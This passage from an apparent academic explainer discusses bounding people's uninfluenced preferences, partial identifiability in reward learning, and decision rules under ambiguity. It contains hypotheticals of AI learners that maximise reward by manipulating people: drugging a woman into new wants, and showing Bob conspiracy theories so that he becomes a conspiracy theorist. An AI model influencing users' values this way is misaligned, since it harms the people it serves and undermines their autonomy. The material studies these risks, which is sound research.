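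This is a good answer to what exposed people prefer now, but it could be badly wrong about what they would have wanted without the campaign. The shop varied the product's position, but both halves had seen the campaign, so comparing them can't measure the campaign's influence. With baselines for both groups and trends that differ by at most 3 points, *q* was between 44% and 50%.

Goldin and Reck give an example in which the consistency principle fails. People choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and either can be the default. Suppose the choice is between $80 today and $100 in a month, and some people value any delayed payment at only 70% of its amount. They take the $80 under both defaults, because $100 in a month is worth only $70 to them today. If they had to decide a year ahead, both payments would be delayed, so they would choose to wait for the $100. Someone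 who regards the patient choice as the better guide to their welfare would say that they make the same mistake under each default. The method would still classify them as consistent people who prefer the $80. To detect the problem, the analyst would also need data on choices people made in advance.

The same problem is more severe for the patient whose medicine permanently changed what she wants. If every recorded choice came after she took the medicine, her choices may be perfectly consistent across menus, defaults and years. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would then leave one option on each menu, as it would for someone with stable tastes and no influence. A weaker influence might have left her wavering between old and new wants, and the rule would have kept the options that matched either. A more complete influence can therefore make the answer more precise, even though the answer gives no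 information about what she would have wanted without that influence.

Bernheim and Rangel consider narrowing the set of choices to those that are coherent with one another, but acknowledge that all behaviour is coherent within a narrow enough scope. The years since the patient took the medicine could be narrow enough. An analyst could instead set aside every choice that the medicine may have influenced, but that would leave none.

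For people with dementia or severe brain injuries, whose choices may all be suspect, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose decisions are not suspect. Similarity could be judged partly by whether they respond to particular outcomes with the same pleasure or distress. If the medicine also changed what the patient enjoys, the choices of people matched to her present responses would still reflect that change. The analyst would need people who resemble her as she would have been without the medicine, and would have to assume either that she would have wanted what they want or that her wants would have differed from theirs only within some limit.

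## What does the range become when the learner needs a reward function?

So far each unknown has been a single number, such as a share of people or one woman's rating of a product. A value learner that acts on someone's behalf usually needs more than one number, because it has to compare many possible outcomes, including some that have never happened. Machine learning researchers therefore often represent what a person values as a *reward function*, which gives a score to everything that can happen at each step. The best course of action is the one with the highest expected total score.

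*Reward learning* means inferring a reward function from evidence. The evidence can be demonstrations of what a person does or comparisons in which a person says which of two courses of events is better. The *feasible set* contains all reward functions that fit the evidence. It is a range in the sense used so far, but it contains functions instead of numbers.

### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

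Suppose a woman can go to a shop and then either buy a product or leave without it. One reward function gives 10 points for buying the product and nothing for anything else. Another gives 4 points for arriving at the shop, 6 for buying the product and −4 for leaving without it. If later points count as much as earlier ones, a trip is worth 10 under both functions if she buys the product and 0 if she doesn't. She would behave the same way under both, so we could not tell from a complete record of her trips whether she likes being in the shop.

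Moving points between steps in this way is called *potential shaping*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of evidence the same, even with unlimited data. It cites Manski and Tamer as models for describing the ambiguity instead of adding assumptions until one answer remains.

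Another such change involves chance. Suppose the product works only half the time. It may be worth 10 points to her when it works and 0 when it fails, or 8 when it works and 2 when it fails. The average is 5 either way, so her purchases would be the same. The table gives some of their results. "Noisy" means that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, according to a formula that the analyst knows.

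| Unlimited evidence of this kind | Changes to the reward function that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Noisy choices in every situation | Moving points between steps, or between chance outcomes with the same average |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Moving points between steps; changing the scores of steps that can never be reached |
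| Noisy comparisons that include single steps | Changing the scores of impossible steps |

Noise in people's choices helps because it shows how strong a preference is. A person who never made mistakes would pick the better option every time, whether the difference in value was large or small. If someone picks one option over another 73% of the time, the usual formula puts the difference at 1 unit. But this estimate depends on the formula. If people are twice as consistent as the analyst assumed, the difference is only half a unit.

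Much of this ambiguity is harmless. Moving points between steps never changes which action is best, so a learner that only has to choose actions can use either function for the shopping trip. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence are enough to choose the best actions in the environment where the learner collected them. Error-free comparisons are an exception. Knowing that a woman prefers a great product to a decent one, and a decent one to a bad one, doesn't show whether she would swap the decent product for an even chance of getting the great one or the bad one.

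The ambiguity matters more when circumstances change. Suppose the manufacturer fixes the product so that it always works, and a rival product is worth 9 points. The fixed product is better than the rival if it is worth 10 and worse if it is worth 8. Scores of 100 and −90 also average 5, so her earlier purchases put no limit on what the fixed product is worth. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for demonstrations. When scores depend on outcomes as well as actions, reward functions that fit the old behaviour can give an action any expected score wherever the chances of different outcomes change. Asking her to compare a working product with a broken one would help, but watching more purchases of the old product would not.

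In simulations of small grid worlds, *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) similarly found that the size of the feasible set depended on the layouts the learner saw, not on the amount of feedback. Some layouts left a thin wedge of possible rewards, while others left a much larger region.

### What an influence adds

All of this ambiguity would exist even if nobody had ever influenced the woman. If a campaign has changed what she wants, her choices are again evidence only of what she wants now. Observing more choices narrows the feasible set around her present reward function, and the reward function she would have had without the campaign may lie outside that set.

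Suppose her choices show that the product is now worth between 75 and 85 points to her on a 100-point scale. If the campaign could only have raised that value, and by at most 15 points as assumed earlier, the product would be worth between 60 and 85 points to her without the campaign. Better evidence of her present values could narrow this range, but only to a width of 15 points, because the size of the campaign's effect would still be unknown.

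In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) draw a related distinction between having evidence that fits many reward functions and having the wrong *behavioural model*, the assumed rule for how rewards produce behaviour. A learner has the wrong behavioural model if it treats an influenced person's choices as direct evidence of her uninfluenced values.

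### Without a behavioural model, any reward fits

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner could infer if it assumed nothing about how values produce behaviour. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, the process, including all the person's biases, that turns the reward function into actions. They suppose the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

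Even this learner can't rule out any reward function, because for each one there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Whatever the learner does on the person's behalf, under some reward function the result falls short of the best possible one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

One might hope to solve this by choosing the simplest explanation, but several absurd explanations are very simple:

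- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do at each moment.
- The person wants the opposite of what they do at each moment and always picks the worst action.

A sensible explanation of someone's behavior also has an opposite that fits the same behavior and is about equally simple. For example, a woman who is good at getting products she likes behaves exactly like a woman who is bad at avoiding products she hates. This is enough to show that choosing the simplest explanation cannot settle what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify when each bias occurs and how strong it is.

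The learner therefore needs what they call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. It cannot get these from behaviour alone. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants.

An appendix applies the same framework to manipulative advertisements, propaganda and drug injections. Suppose a learner knows what a person would do with and without a drug. The drug may have given the person new wants, which she pursues rationally, or it may have left her wants unchanged and made her act against them. Her behaviour fits both explanations. With complete data on both cases, the learner could tell what the person would choose without the drug, but not which explanation is right.

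This matters for a learner that can influence people itself. Suppose it can either get her 10 points by serving her existing wants or drug her into wanting something easy to supply. Drugging her would be worth 100 points if the new wants counted and 9.5 if only the old ones did. If the learner gives the new wants a 1% chance of counting, the expected score from drugging her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, which is more than 10, so a learner that maximised expected reward would drug her.

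### Assuming less than perfect rationality

Later researchers have looked for assumptions between perfect rationality and none at all. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. Suppose two people have the same values, one picks option A and the other picks option B. If A is at most 0.2 worse than the best option and B is at most 0.1 worse, then A is at most 0.1 better than B and at most 0.2 worse.

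Each new person adds a constraint, so the feasible set can only shrink. Kim and colleagues prove that if people's behaviour is varied enough to rule out the wrong reward functions, the set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would give, even if nobody in the data is close to perfect. The proof holds only if the stated limits are true. If a limit is too low, the method may discard the right reward function.

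Such a limit could also allow for an influence. If a campaign led someone to choose its product over a rival, an analyst might assume that the product is at most 0.2 worse than the rival by the values that person would have had without the campaign. As with the caps on persuasion, the analyst has to defend the figure with evidence from elsewhere.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as someone trying different kinds of film. If the analyst assumes only that the person's average loss from mistakes shrinks towards zero, the learner inferring their preferences can find the best option, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the others. If the person's estimates converge on the truth and the noise in their choices follows the usual formula, the learner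 can also recover each option's score, once it fixes the total of the scores.

More realistic behavioural models do not always reduce ambiguity. Most methods assume that people discount future rewards at a constant rate, but the person in the last section who valued any delayed payment at 70% of its amount does not discount this way. Skalse and Abate (2025) conclude in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* that demonstrations alone can be insufficient to characterise such people's preferences.

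### Why separate intervals are not enough

A learner that replaces a set of functions with a separate interval for each option's value can lose information it needs. Suppose options A and B are each worth between 0 and 1, and A is worth exactly 0.2 more than B. Then B is worth between 0 and 0.8, and A between 0.2 and 1. From these intervals alone, B could be better by as much as 0.6. But A is always better in the joint set, which keeps track of which values occur together.

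An analyst can know the difference between two ratings without knowing what either would have been without influence. For example, if a campaign for a whole type of product raised a woman's ratings of two brands by the same unknown amount, the gap between her ratings is the same as it would have been without the campaign. If the campaign might have favoured one brand, the gap is uncertain too, and the joint set may no longer be enough to tell which brand she would have rated higher.

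To compare options A and B, the learner should therefore calculate the smallest and largest values of A's reward minus B's across the reward functions in the feasible set. If the smallest value is above zero, A is better under all of them.

### What the learner will use the answer for

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) builds a general method on this idea by treating each piece of feedback as a constraint. For example, if someone says that one course of events is at least as good as another, the learner discards every reward function that gives the first a lower total reward than the second. The reward functions that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set.

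They then define a loss for the intended use, *L*(*r*, *x*), which is how bad it would be to give answer *x* if *r* were the true reward function. The learner gives the answer whose largest loss across the feasible set is smallest. If it is choosing what to do, the loss is the shortfall from the best available course of action, so the method amounts to minimax regret.

Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss of the chosen answer the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for that use. In the example of A and B, a learner that has to state the value of A should say 0.6, which could be wrong by 0.4, so the feedback's uninformativeness for that use is 0.4. If the learner instead has to state how much better A is than B, the same feedback has an uninformativeness of 0, because the answer 0.2 can't be wrong.

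If a woman either would or would not have wanted the product without the campaign, her Y0 is 0 or 1. For a learner that knows nothing more and has to state a number, the safest answer is 0.5, which keeps its largest possible error to 0.5 even though it cannot be the true value. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the safest reward function may likewise lie outside the feasible set, whereas existing methods usually pick an arbitrary function inside it.

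The Rob-ReL algorithm only estimates how much better one *policy* (a rule for what to do in each situation) is than another. It accepts demonstrations with a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best, and error-free comparisons of courses of events or policies. It finds the smallest and largest difference between the two policies over the feasible set and reports the midpoint, which is off by at most half the distance between those two values. Finite data adds an estimation error, which can be made as small as desired with a manageable number of samples.

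In the experiment, a simulated person called Alice travelled along a three-lane road scattered with balls, squares and triangles, which were worth 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to her. The algorithm had to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the difference could still be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm estimated it at the midpoint, 0.2, which could be off by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set could have given an error of up to 1.64.

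The answer was only 0.19 away from the truth, but the range includes zero, so the feedback did not establish which policy Alice prefers. The experiment was also easier than a real case, because the researchers generated feedback that was consistent with her true values. A real person's feedback might contain contradictions that leave no reward function in the feasible set.

### Predicting choices in new circumstances

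Sometimes a learner only needs to predict what an agent would choose, without knowing its whole reward function. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derive limits on such predictions for AI systems. They assume that the system picks whatever it expects to give the best result, and that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where it was observed.

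One of their examples is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, X and W. The observer wants to predict its choice for patients who also take a second drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. In the existing data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of them do well on X, and half of them do well on W. The data do not show how the other 60% would do if their blood pressure were good.

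The worst-case calculation is then the same as for the campaign. With the second drug, X would succeed for between 40% and 100% of patients, and W for between 20% and 80%. The AI could believe that X is better by up to 80 percentage points or worse by up to 40, so the observer can't predict its choice. Subtracting the separate limits is correct here because nothing in the data links the two unknowns. If 90% of patients had good blood pressure and the success rates among them stayed the same, X would be better by at least 35 points, and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose it.

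Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision in this way, and show that watching the system in several environments can narrow the limits. They also prove that no amount of past behaviour can rule out any decision if the AI knows only that something will change, not how.

These results assume that the observer can see how well each decision turned out by the agent's own standard. If the AI cares about something unrelated to the measured outcome, the observer can't predict anything. A partial link helps a little. If at least 90% of the patients who do well by the measured outcome also do well by the AI's standard, the AI could believe that X is worse than W by up to 64 points, or that W is worse than X by up to 82 points.

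The example also assumes that the second drug does not change the AI's standard, so the method alone could not predict what an exposed woman would have chosen without the campaign.

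## What if there is no single uninfluenced value to bound?

Every range so far rests on the assumption that there is a fact about what people would have valued without the influence. That assumption can fail. "Without the campaign" may describe several different worlds, people may have had no settled wants until someone asked, or the wants they have now may be the ones that count.

### Which world counts as uninfluenced?

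If the campaign had not run, its advertising slots might have stayed empty, or a rival might have bought them and made this type of product more popular. Suppose *q*, the share of exposed people who would have wanted the product, is between 0.40 and 0.50 if the slots had stayed empty, and between 0.55 and 0.70 if the rival had bought them. An analyst who has to cover both cases must allow values from 0.40 to 0.50 and from 0.55 to 0.70.

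A single interval from 0.40 to 0.70 would hide the fact that its two ends come from different comparisons. The campaign raised the share who want the product by 20 to 30 points compared with no advertising, and by 0 to 15 points compared with the rival's campaign. Better data might narrow the estimated share to 0.46 with no advertising and 0.62 with the rival's campaign, but it would not reduce these to one value.

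Sometimes the analyst wants to know what would actually have happened, which is a question of fact. If the rival would have reached a random 30% of the 400 people and the rest would have seen no advertising, then *q* is at least 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.55, or 0.445, and at most 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.70, or 0.56. This range includes the gap between 0.50 and 0.55 because it describes a mixture of the two worlds. Knowing the rival's plans doesn't help someone who wants to know what people would have wanted if nobody had advertised to them.

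Researchers who study social media have the same difficulty. To measure how much a platform's algorithm amplifies content, they have compared it with a reverse-chronological feed, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that the right baseline is debated. A chronological feed also influences people, because it favours accounts that post often.

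Removing every influence would not work either, because it would leave a person with no recognisable values to measure. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, points out that people choose their goals from a starting point that society, the media, family and friends gave them.

The best reply is to name both the influence and what would have replaced it, choosing the replacement to suit the decision. A regulator considering a ban on all such advertising needs the range of 0.40 to 0.50. If the ban would cover only this campaign, and the rival would take over its slots, the regulator needs the range of 0.55 to 0.70.

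### Wants that form when someone asks

Many psychologists think people often construct a preference at the moment of choice instead of consulting one they already have. The shopper whose spending on wine depended on an arbitrary number may never have had an amount in mind. Pettigrew describes experiments by the psychologists Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji, in which people who saw two consumer items in quick succession were more likely to choose the first. He notes that this happens when people have no strong prior preference. They may have considered both items and valued them about equally, or never considered either.

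Suppose we could observe the 400 exposed people in the history without the campaign. However we asked, 160 would say they want the product and 180 would say they don't. The other 60 would say yes only if the survey listed the product first. Then *q* is 0.55 with the product listed first and 0.40 with it listed last, even though we know everything about that history. An analyst can still bound *q* for a particular version of the question, or bound the three shares separately, but it would be a mistake to assume the 60 have a hidden yes or no.

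It is debatable how common such people are. *The Synthesis of Preference* reports the marketing researcher Itamar Simonson's argument that many demonstrations of constructed preferences could result from the experimental methods and the difficulty of judging absolute values. Someone may have no idea what a bottle of wine is worth in dollars and still reliably prefer red to white. Bouacida and Martin's data fit this view, since ordinary inconsistency left few options unranked.

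Constructed preferences are a particular problem for a value learner that interacts with people because, as *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out, such a system helps produce the signals it is supposed to optimise. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements change because their preferences are not yet well formed, and suggests presenting more scenarios until those preferences are well formed. That is reasonable if the scenarios help people work out what they think, but the order and choice of scenarios could also determine which preferences they form.

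Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reply that a standard can guide decisions even if it is unknown and perhaps unknowable. If one option is better by every standard that might be right, a decision-maker can choose it without knowing which standard is right. For example, someone buying for the 60 undecided people could choose a cheaper product that these people would like at least as much as the alternative, whichever way the survey asked them.

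This reply assumes that some standard exists, but the psychological objection is that there may not be one. Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule for ranking options uses only people's choices. Thoma (2021) argues that the rule survives the economist Robert Sugden's criticism of theories that attribute hidden, consistent preferences to people.

### When the changed values are her own

The patient whose medicine permanently changed what she wants may insist that her present wants are hers, and she will live with any decision others make for her. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, argues that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant to what you prudentially ought to do. On this view, it does not matter what the patient would have thought of her present life if she had never taken the medicine.

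Philosophers discuss a similar problem with *adaptive preferences*, which people form in response to their circumstances, often by coming to want only what they can get. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be both good and bad for a person. Once someone has changed, getting what she now wants may be better for her than getting what she would otherwise have wanted, but her earlier self might have been better off changing in some other way.

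The case against relying on a person's present values is that an influence can cause the person to approve of it. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may nudge people towards a choice if those people would afterwards judge themselves better off. Pettigrew's counterexample is a man who prefers to remain child-free. If the government nudges him into adopting, he will love the child and be glad of the nudge, but only because it changed his values.

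Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, presents a related puzzle. It seems reasonable to work on a paper instead of going to a film because you will be glad you did, but much less reasonable to leave a baby's deafness uncured because the baby will probably grow up to be glad of it.

Requiring approval both before and after the change does not solve the problem. Pettigrew gives these figures for how much a person values each life:

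| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers adopting at both times, yet adopting leads to a life he will value at only 12. Pettigrew's solution is to score each possible life by a weighted average of how the person would value it at different times during that life. If the present self gets a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4, adopting scores 38 for the happy parent and 99 for the unhappy one. Remaining child-free would not change either person's values, so it scores 12 for the happy parent and 120 for the unhappy one. The happy parent should therefore adopt and the unhappy one should not.

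Disagreement about the weights makes little difference here, because from the standpoint of the person deciding, both verdicts hold for any weight on the future self above about 7%. Pettigrew accepts that a nudge towards adopting would then be legitimate for the happy parent, provided the weighted scores he uses afterwards also favour it.

For the patient, this method gives some weight to the woman she was before the medicine, because that woman is part of her life, but none to the woman she would be today without it, who never existed. A diary from before the medicine would therefore count for more than a perfect estimate of what she would value today without it.

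The strongest reason to consult the counterfactual value anyway is that otherwise anyone who changed a person's values thoroughly enough could cite her approval as justification. Pettigrew has a related worry about governments. He thinks some nudges are wrong because an actor with great power over people's lives shapes their goals. But this is an objection to the influence, and it doesn't follow that others should override the person's wants afterwards. If an advertising campaign makes people want a product, what they would have wanted without it seems highly relevant to whether the advertiser should run another campaign, but less relevant to whether a shop should sell the product to someone who wants it now.

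One could also ask the patient whether she endorses her new wants once she knows how they arose, but the medicine may have changed her standards for endorsing them. Voorhoeve (2006), in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that people care which preferences they have, and that these higher-order preferences can change too. He concludes that this weakens the case for measuring welfare by whether people get what they prefer.

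How the medicine worked also matters. If it relieved a long depression, most people would trust her present wants more than her old ones. They would probably trust her old wants more if it had made her a compulsive gambler. The size of the change could be the same in both cases, so a bound on that size would not distinguish them.

### Eight ways to score a changing person

Carroll and colleagues model these disagreements with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. Each step has a state of the world, *s*, and a cognitive state of the person, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. An AI system's action, *a*, can change both. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which scores the move from *s* to *s*′. The total score is the sum over all steps, but the designer has to decide which θ's reward function to use at each step.

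In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but would become a conspiracy theorist if the system showed him some. At each step, his present self gives the system 10 points for doing nothing and −100 for showing him conspiracy theories. His influenced self would give it −100 for doing nothing and 100 for showing him conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this *normatively ambiguous*, because no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

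They compare eight notions of what it means for a system to be aligned with someone who can change. The table shows what each recommends for Bob over three or more steps.

| Notion of alignment | How it scores a course of action | Recommendation for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the person as they are at that step | Influence him |
| Final reward | Every step by the person as they are at the end | Influence him |
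| Initial reward | Every step by the person as they are at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the person as they would have been without the system | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the system may not alter how the person's values develop | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, by the person as they are now | Do nothing |
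| Privileged reward | Every step by one reward function that the designer selects | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | By every reward function the person could have, none of which may rate the result below inaction | Do nothing |

Real-time reward favours influencing Bob because three steps of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while doing nothing scores 30. Initial and myopic reward protect Bob, but a system using either would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he already were one. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD also protect him, but they often permit only inaction, which would be a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapy chatbot that people use because they want to change.

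Natural shifts reward is the notion that relies on counterfactual values. Carroll and colleagues test it with the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who does nothing to pursue it and would dislike a poet's life. Without the system, he would keep the ambition. A system that knew this exactly and acted on it would push him to become a poet and keep him at it, however unhappy he was.

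They then change the story without changing the numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. If it did, she would feel energised and want the nudges. Many people would say that the system should influence Diana but not Bob. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no general formula can give both answers. A designer could add to the model whatever distinguishes the two cases, but Carroll and colleagues doubt anyone could do this for every situation a real system encounters.

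They also doubt that a person has one "true" reward function that would settle such cases. They argue that even if it exists, finding it would require a perfect model of human biases or a person with ideal knowledge and judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) reports Kanwal and Tran's proposal to treat alignment as regulating how AI systems influence the development of people's preferences. That aim seems sensible, but a regulator would still need a reason to allow the influence on Diana and forbid the influence on Bob.

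### Ignorance and disagreement

Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and how each action would change it. None of the difficulty comes from missing data, so bounding that data would not remove it.

Treating the two Bobs as candidates for one unknown reward function can also give arbitrary results. Suppose a system must either influence Bob at every step or never do so, and it uses *minimax regret*, which picks the option with the smaller worst-case shortfall. Influencing him falls 110 points a step short by his present self's scores, and doing nothing falls 200 short by his influenced self's scores, so the system influences him. Doubling all of his present self's scores would leave his preferences unchanged, but it would raise the 110 to 220 and reverse the decision. Carroll and colleagues expect minimax regret to have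 this problem because it compares the scores of different selves and nothing sets a common scale.

The same distinction applies to the woman who rates the product at 80 after the campaign. An analyst who thinks she would have rated it between 25 and 65 without the campaign is uncertain about a fact, and better evidence might narrow that range to 45. People could still disagree about whether 45 or 80 should guide how others treat her. An interval from 45 to 80 would misrepresent that disagreement, because it includes ratings such as 60 that she would not give with or without the campaign. A weighted average such as 70 would be a compromise between the two claims, not an estimate.

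An analyst can avoid this confusion by reporting a separate range for each world and each self that someone might reasonably think relevant. If every range supports the same decision, nobody has to settle which one matters. If they don't, someone has to choose between them and defend the choice on ethical grounds. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI systems could make acceptable trade-offs of this kind, because people often manage, without a theory, to help friends whose values are changing.

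## How can a value learner act cautiously when it knows only the range?

A value learner that has only a range for what someone would have wanted must still decide what to do for her. Suppose it runs a shopping assistant for one of the 280 exposed people who want the product now. It can buy her the product, refuse, or order it on trial so that she can send it back after a month. Its designers have decided that it matters what she would have wanted without the campaign, and they score the possible results as follows.

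| Action | Value if she would have wanted the product without the campaign | Value if she would not have |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | 10 | −20 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Reversible trial | 6 | −4 |

Let *p* be the probability that she would have wanted it. The expected value is 30*p* − 20 for supplying, 10*p* − 4 for the trial and 0 for withholding. Withholding is therefore best if *p* is below 0.4, the trial if *p* is between 0.4 and 0.8, and supplying if *p* is above 0.8.

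With only the survey, *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. The two monotone assumptions narrow the range to between 0.57 and 1. The learner has to pick one of the three actions and can't choose at random.

### Actions that are never best

An action *dominates* another if it is at least as good for every value in the range and better for some. When *p* is between 0.57 and 1, the trial is worth between 1.7 and 6, so it dominates withholding, and the learner can rule out withholding without knowing *p*. Neither the trial nor supplying dominates the other, because the trial is 4.6 points better if *p* is 0.57 and 4 points worse if *p* is 1. Supplying is best for every value in the range only if the range starts at 0.8 or higher.

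As with reward functions, the learner has to compare actions at each value of *p* rather than compare their overall ranges. For the past buyer in the earlier example, with *p* between 0.74 and 0.79, supplying is worth 2.2 to 3.7 points and the trial 3.4 to 3.9. These ranges overlap, but the trial is worth more at every *p* in that interval.

*Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies* (Kasy, 2016) applies the same idea to public policy. One policy ranks above another only if it does better for every effect that fits the data and assumptions, so some pairs of policies stay unranked. In Kasy's example, Project STAR, schoolchildren were randomly assigned to small or large classes. Some children switched classes, so the data give only ranges for the effects of class size. Kasy could not rank the alternative policies with random assignment as the only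 assumption, but could rank some of them after adding monotonicity assumptions.

The ranking also depended on the goal. Moving teachers towards children who received free lunches clearly raised the scores of the weakest pupils, but its effect on the highest scores was ambiguous. Making classes smaller for everyone clearly raised even the highest scores.

A fixed budget makes ranking harder. Kasy proves that if the data leave open that each group's benefit is proportional to its cost, no two ways of spending the whole budget can be ranked. If our learner could afford only 100 trials, all at the same price, it would have to rule out equal benefits for everyone from its data before it could tell who should get one.

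### Choosing among the remaining actions

Manski reports a consensus that decisions should respect dominance, but there is none on how to choose among the actions that remain once dominated ones are ruled out. *Maximin* picks the action whose worst result within the range is best. Minimax regret, as in the example of Bob, picks the action whose largest shortfall, or *regret*, is smallest. The table applies both rules to the two ranges.

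| Action | Lowest value, *p* from 0.57 to 1 | Largest regret, *p* from 0.57 to 1 | Lowest value, *p* from 0 to 1 | Largest regret, *p* from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | −2.9 | 4.6 | −20 | 20 |
| Withhold | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reversible trial | 1.7 | 4 | −4 | 4 |

For the narrower range, the learner chooses the trial under both rules. For the full range, it withholds under maximin because the trial could lose 4 points, but still chooses the trial under minimax regret because withholding could forgo 10 points.

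Maximin makes sense when a bad result would be intolerable, since it chooses the action with the best worst case. But it ignores how good the other cases are. If the trial gained 1,000 points when she would have wanted the product and lost 1 point when she would not, a maximin learner with the full range would still withhold the trial.

Minimax regret counts missed benefits as well as harms, which is why Manski and the economist Aleksey Tetenov recommended it for choosing medical treatments. But adding an option that nobody would take can change which option it selects. Suppose the learner's range for *p* is 0.57 to 1, and the seller adds a deluxe version worth 11 if she would have wanted the product and −40 if not. The learner would not choose the deluxe version, because its regret could reach 12.6. Yet adding it raises the best possible result at *p* = 1 from 10 to 11, so the trial's largest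 regret rises from 4 to 5. Supplying the standard version still has a largest regret of 4.6, so the learner switches to that from the trial.

A learner can also average over a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible values of *p*. In this example, its choice depends only on the average of *p*. If every value from 0.57 to 1 is equally plausible, the average is 0.79 and the learner picks the trial. If the upper half of the range gets 60% of the probability, the average is 0.81 and the learner supplies.

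Using a prior keeps an extreme value from determining the decision, and the prior is easier to defend if the designers have evidence from similar campaigns. But here a small change in the prior reverses the decision, and the designers can't tell from the survey which prior is better.

A planner who decides for many people can also give them different treatments. Suppose treatment A would succeed for 40% to 70% of patients and treatment B for 30% to 90%, and the data don't link the two rates. If everyone must get the same treatment, maximin picks A and minimax regret picks B. If the planner can divide the patients, Manski's formula for minimax regret assigns B to 56% of them. The largest regret is then 22 percentage points, compared with 40 if everyone gets B. The shopping assistant can't spread the risk this way when it acts for one woman.

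All these methods protect only against values inside the range. If the campaign put some people off, monotone response fails and *p* could be as low as 0.14, in which case the trial would lose 2.6 points on average. Manski notes that decision theory doesn't deal with possibilities the decision-maker hasn't thought of. He also accepts that when no action dominates the rest, a planner can call a choice reasonable but not optimal.

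### Payoffs that depend on what did not happen

The assistant's payoffs depend on what the woman would have wanted in a history that did not occur. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) study payoffs of this kind, which they call *counterfactual utilities*, in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*. In their setting, a payoff depends on the results of both the option the decision-maker chose and the options they rejected.

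Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to allow the next campaign, which would raise the number of people who want a smoke alarm from 160 to 280 out of 400. The regulator counts each person won over as a gain of 1 and each person put off as a loss of 3, because it considers causing harm worse than failing to help. If the campaign puts nobody off, it wins over 120 people and scores 120. If it wins over 240 and puts off 120, it scores 240 − 360 = −120. The regulator knows how many people would want an alarm with and without the campaign, but it still can't tell whether allowing the campaign is better than banning it.

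The difficulty disappears if the regulator counts gains and losses equally, because the score is then 120 either way. This is an example of an *additive* utility, which adds up separate scores for what happens under each option. Koch and colleagues report an earlier proof that additive utilities are the only counterfactual utilities whose expected value can always be calculated from the separate totals. For other utilities, they warn that judging policies by their worst case over the range can be too cautious and may yield no recommendation, and that these problems often grow with the number of treatments. But choosing an additive utility just to get an answer would mean giving up the view that causing harm counts for more than providing an equal benefit.

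Some statisticians think counterfactual utilities are incoherent. Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil use the example of Russian roulette with two guns, one with a 5/6 chance of survival and the other with 6/7. If a utility gives a life saved by choosing the safer gun half the credit of a life saved by choosing the more dangerous one, maximizing that utility can mean choosing the more dangerous gun.

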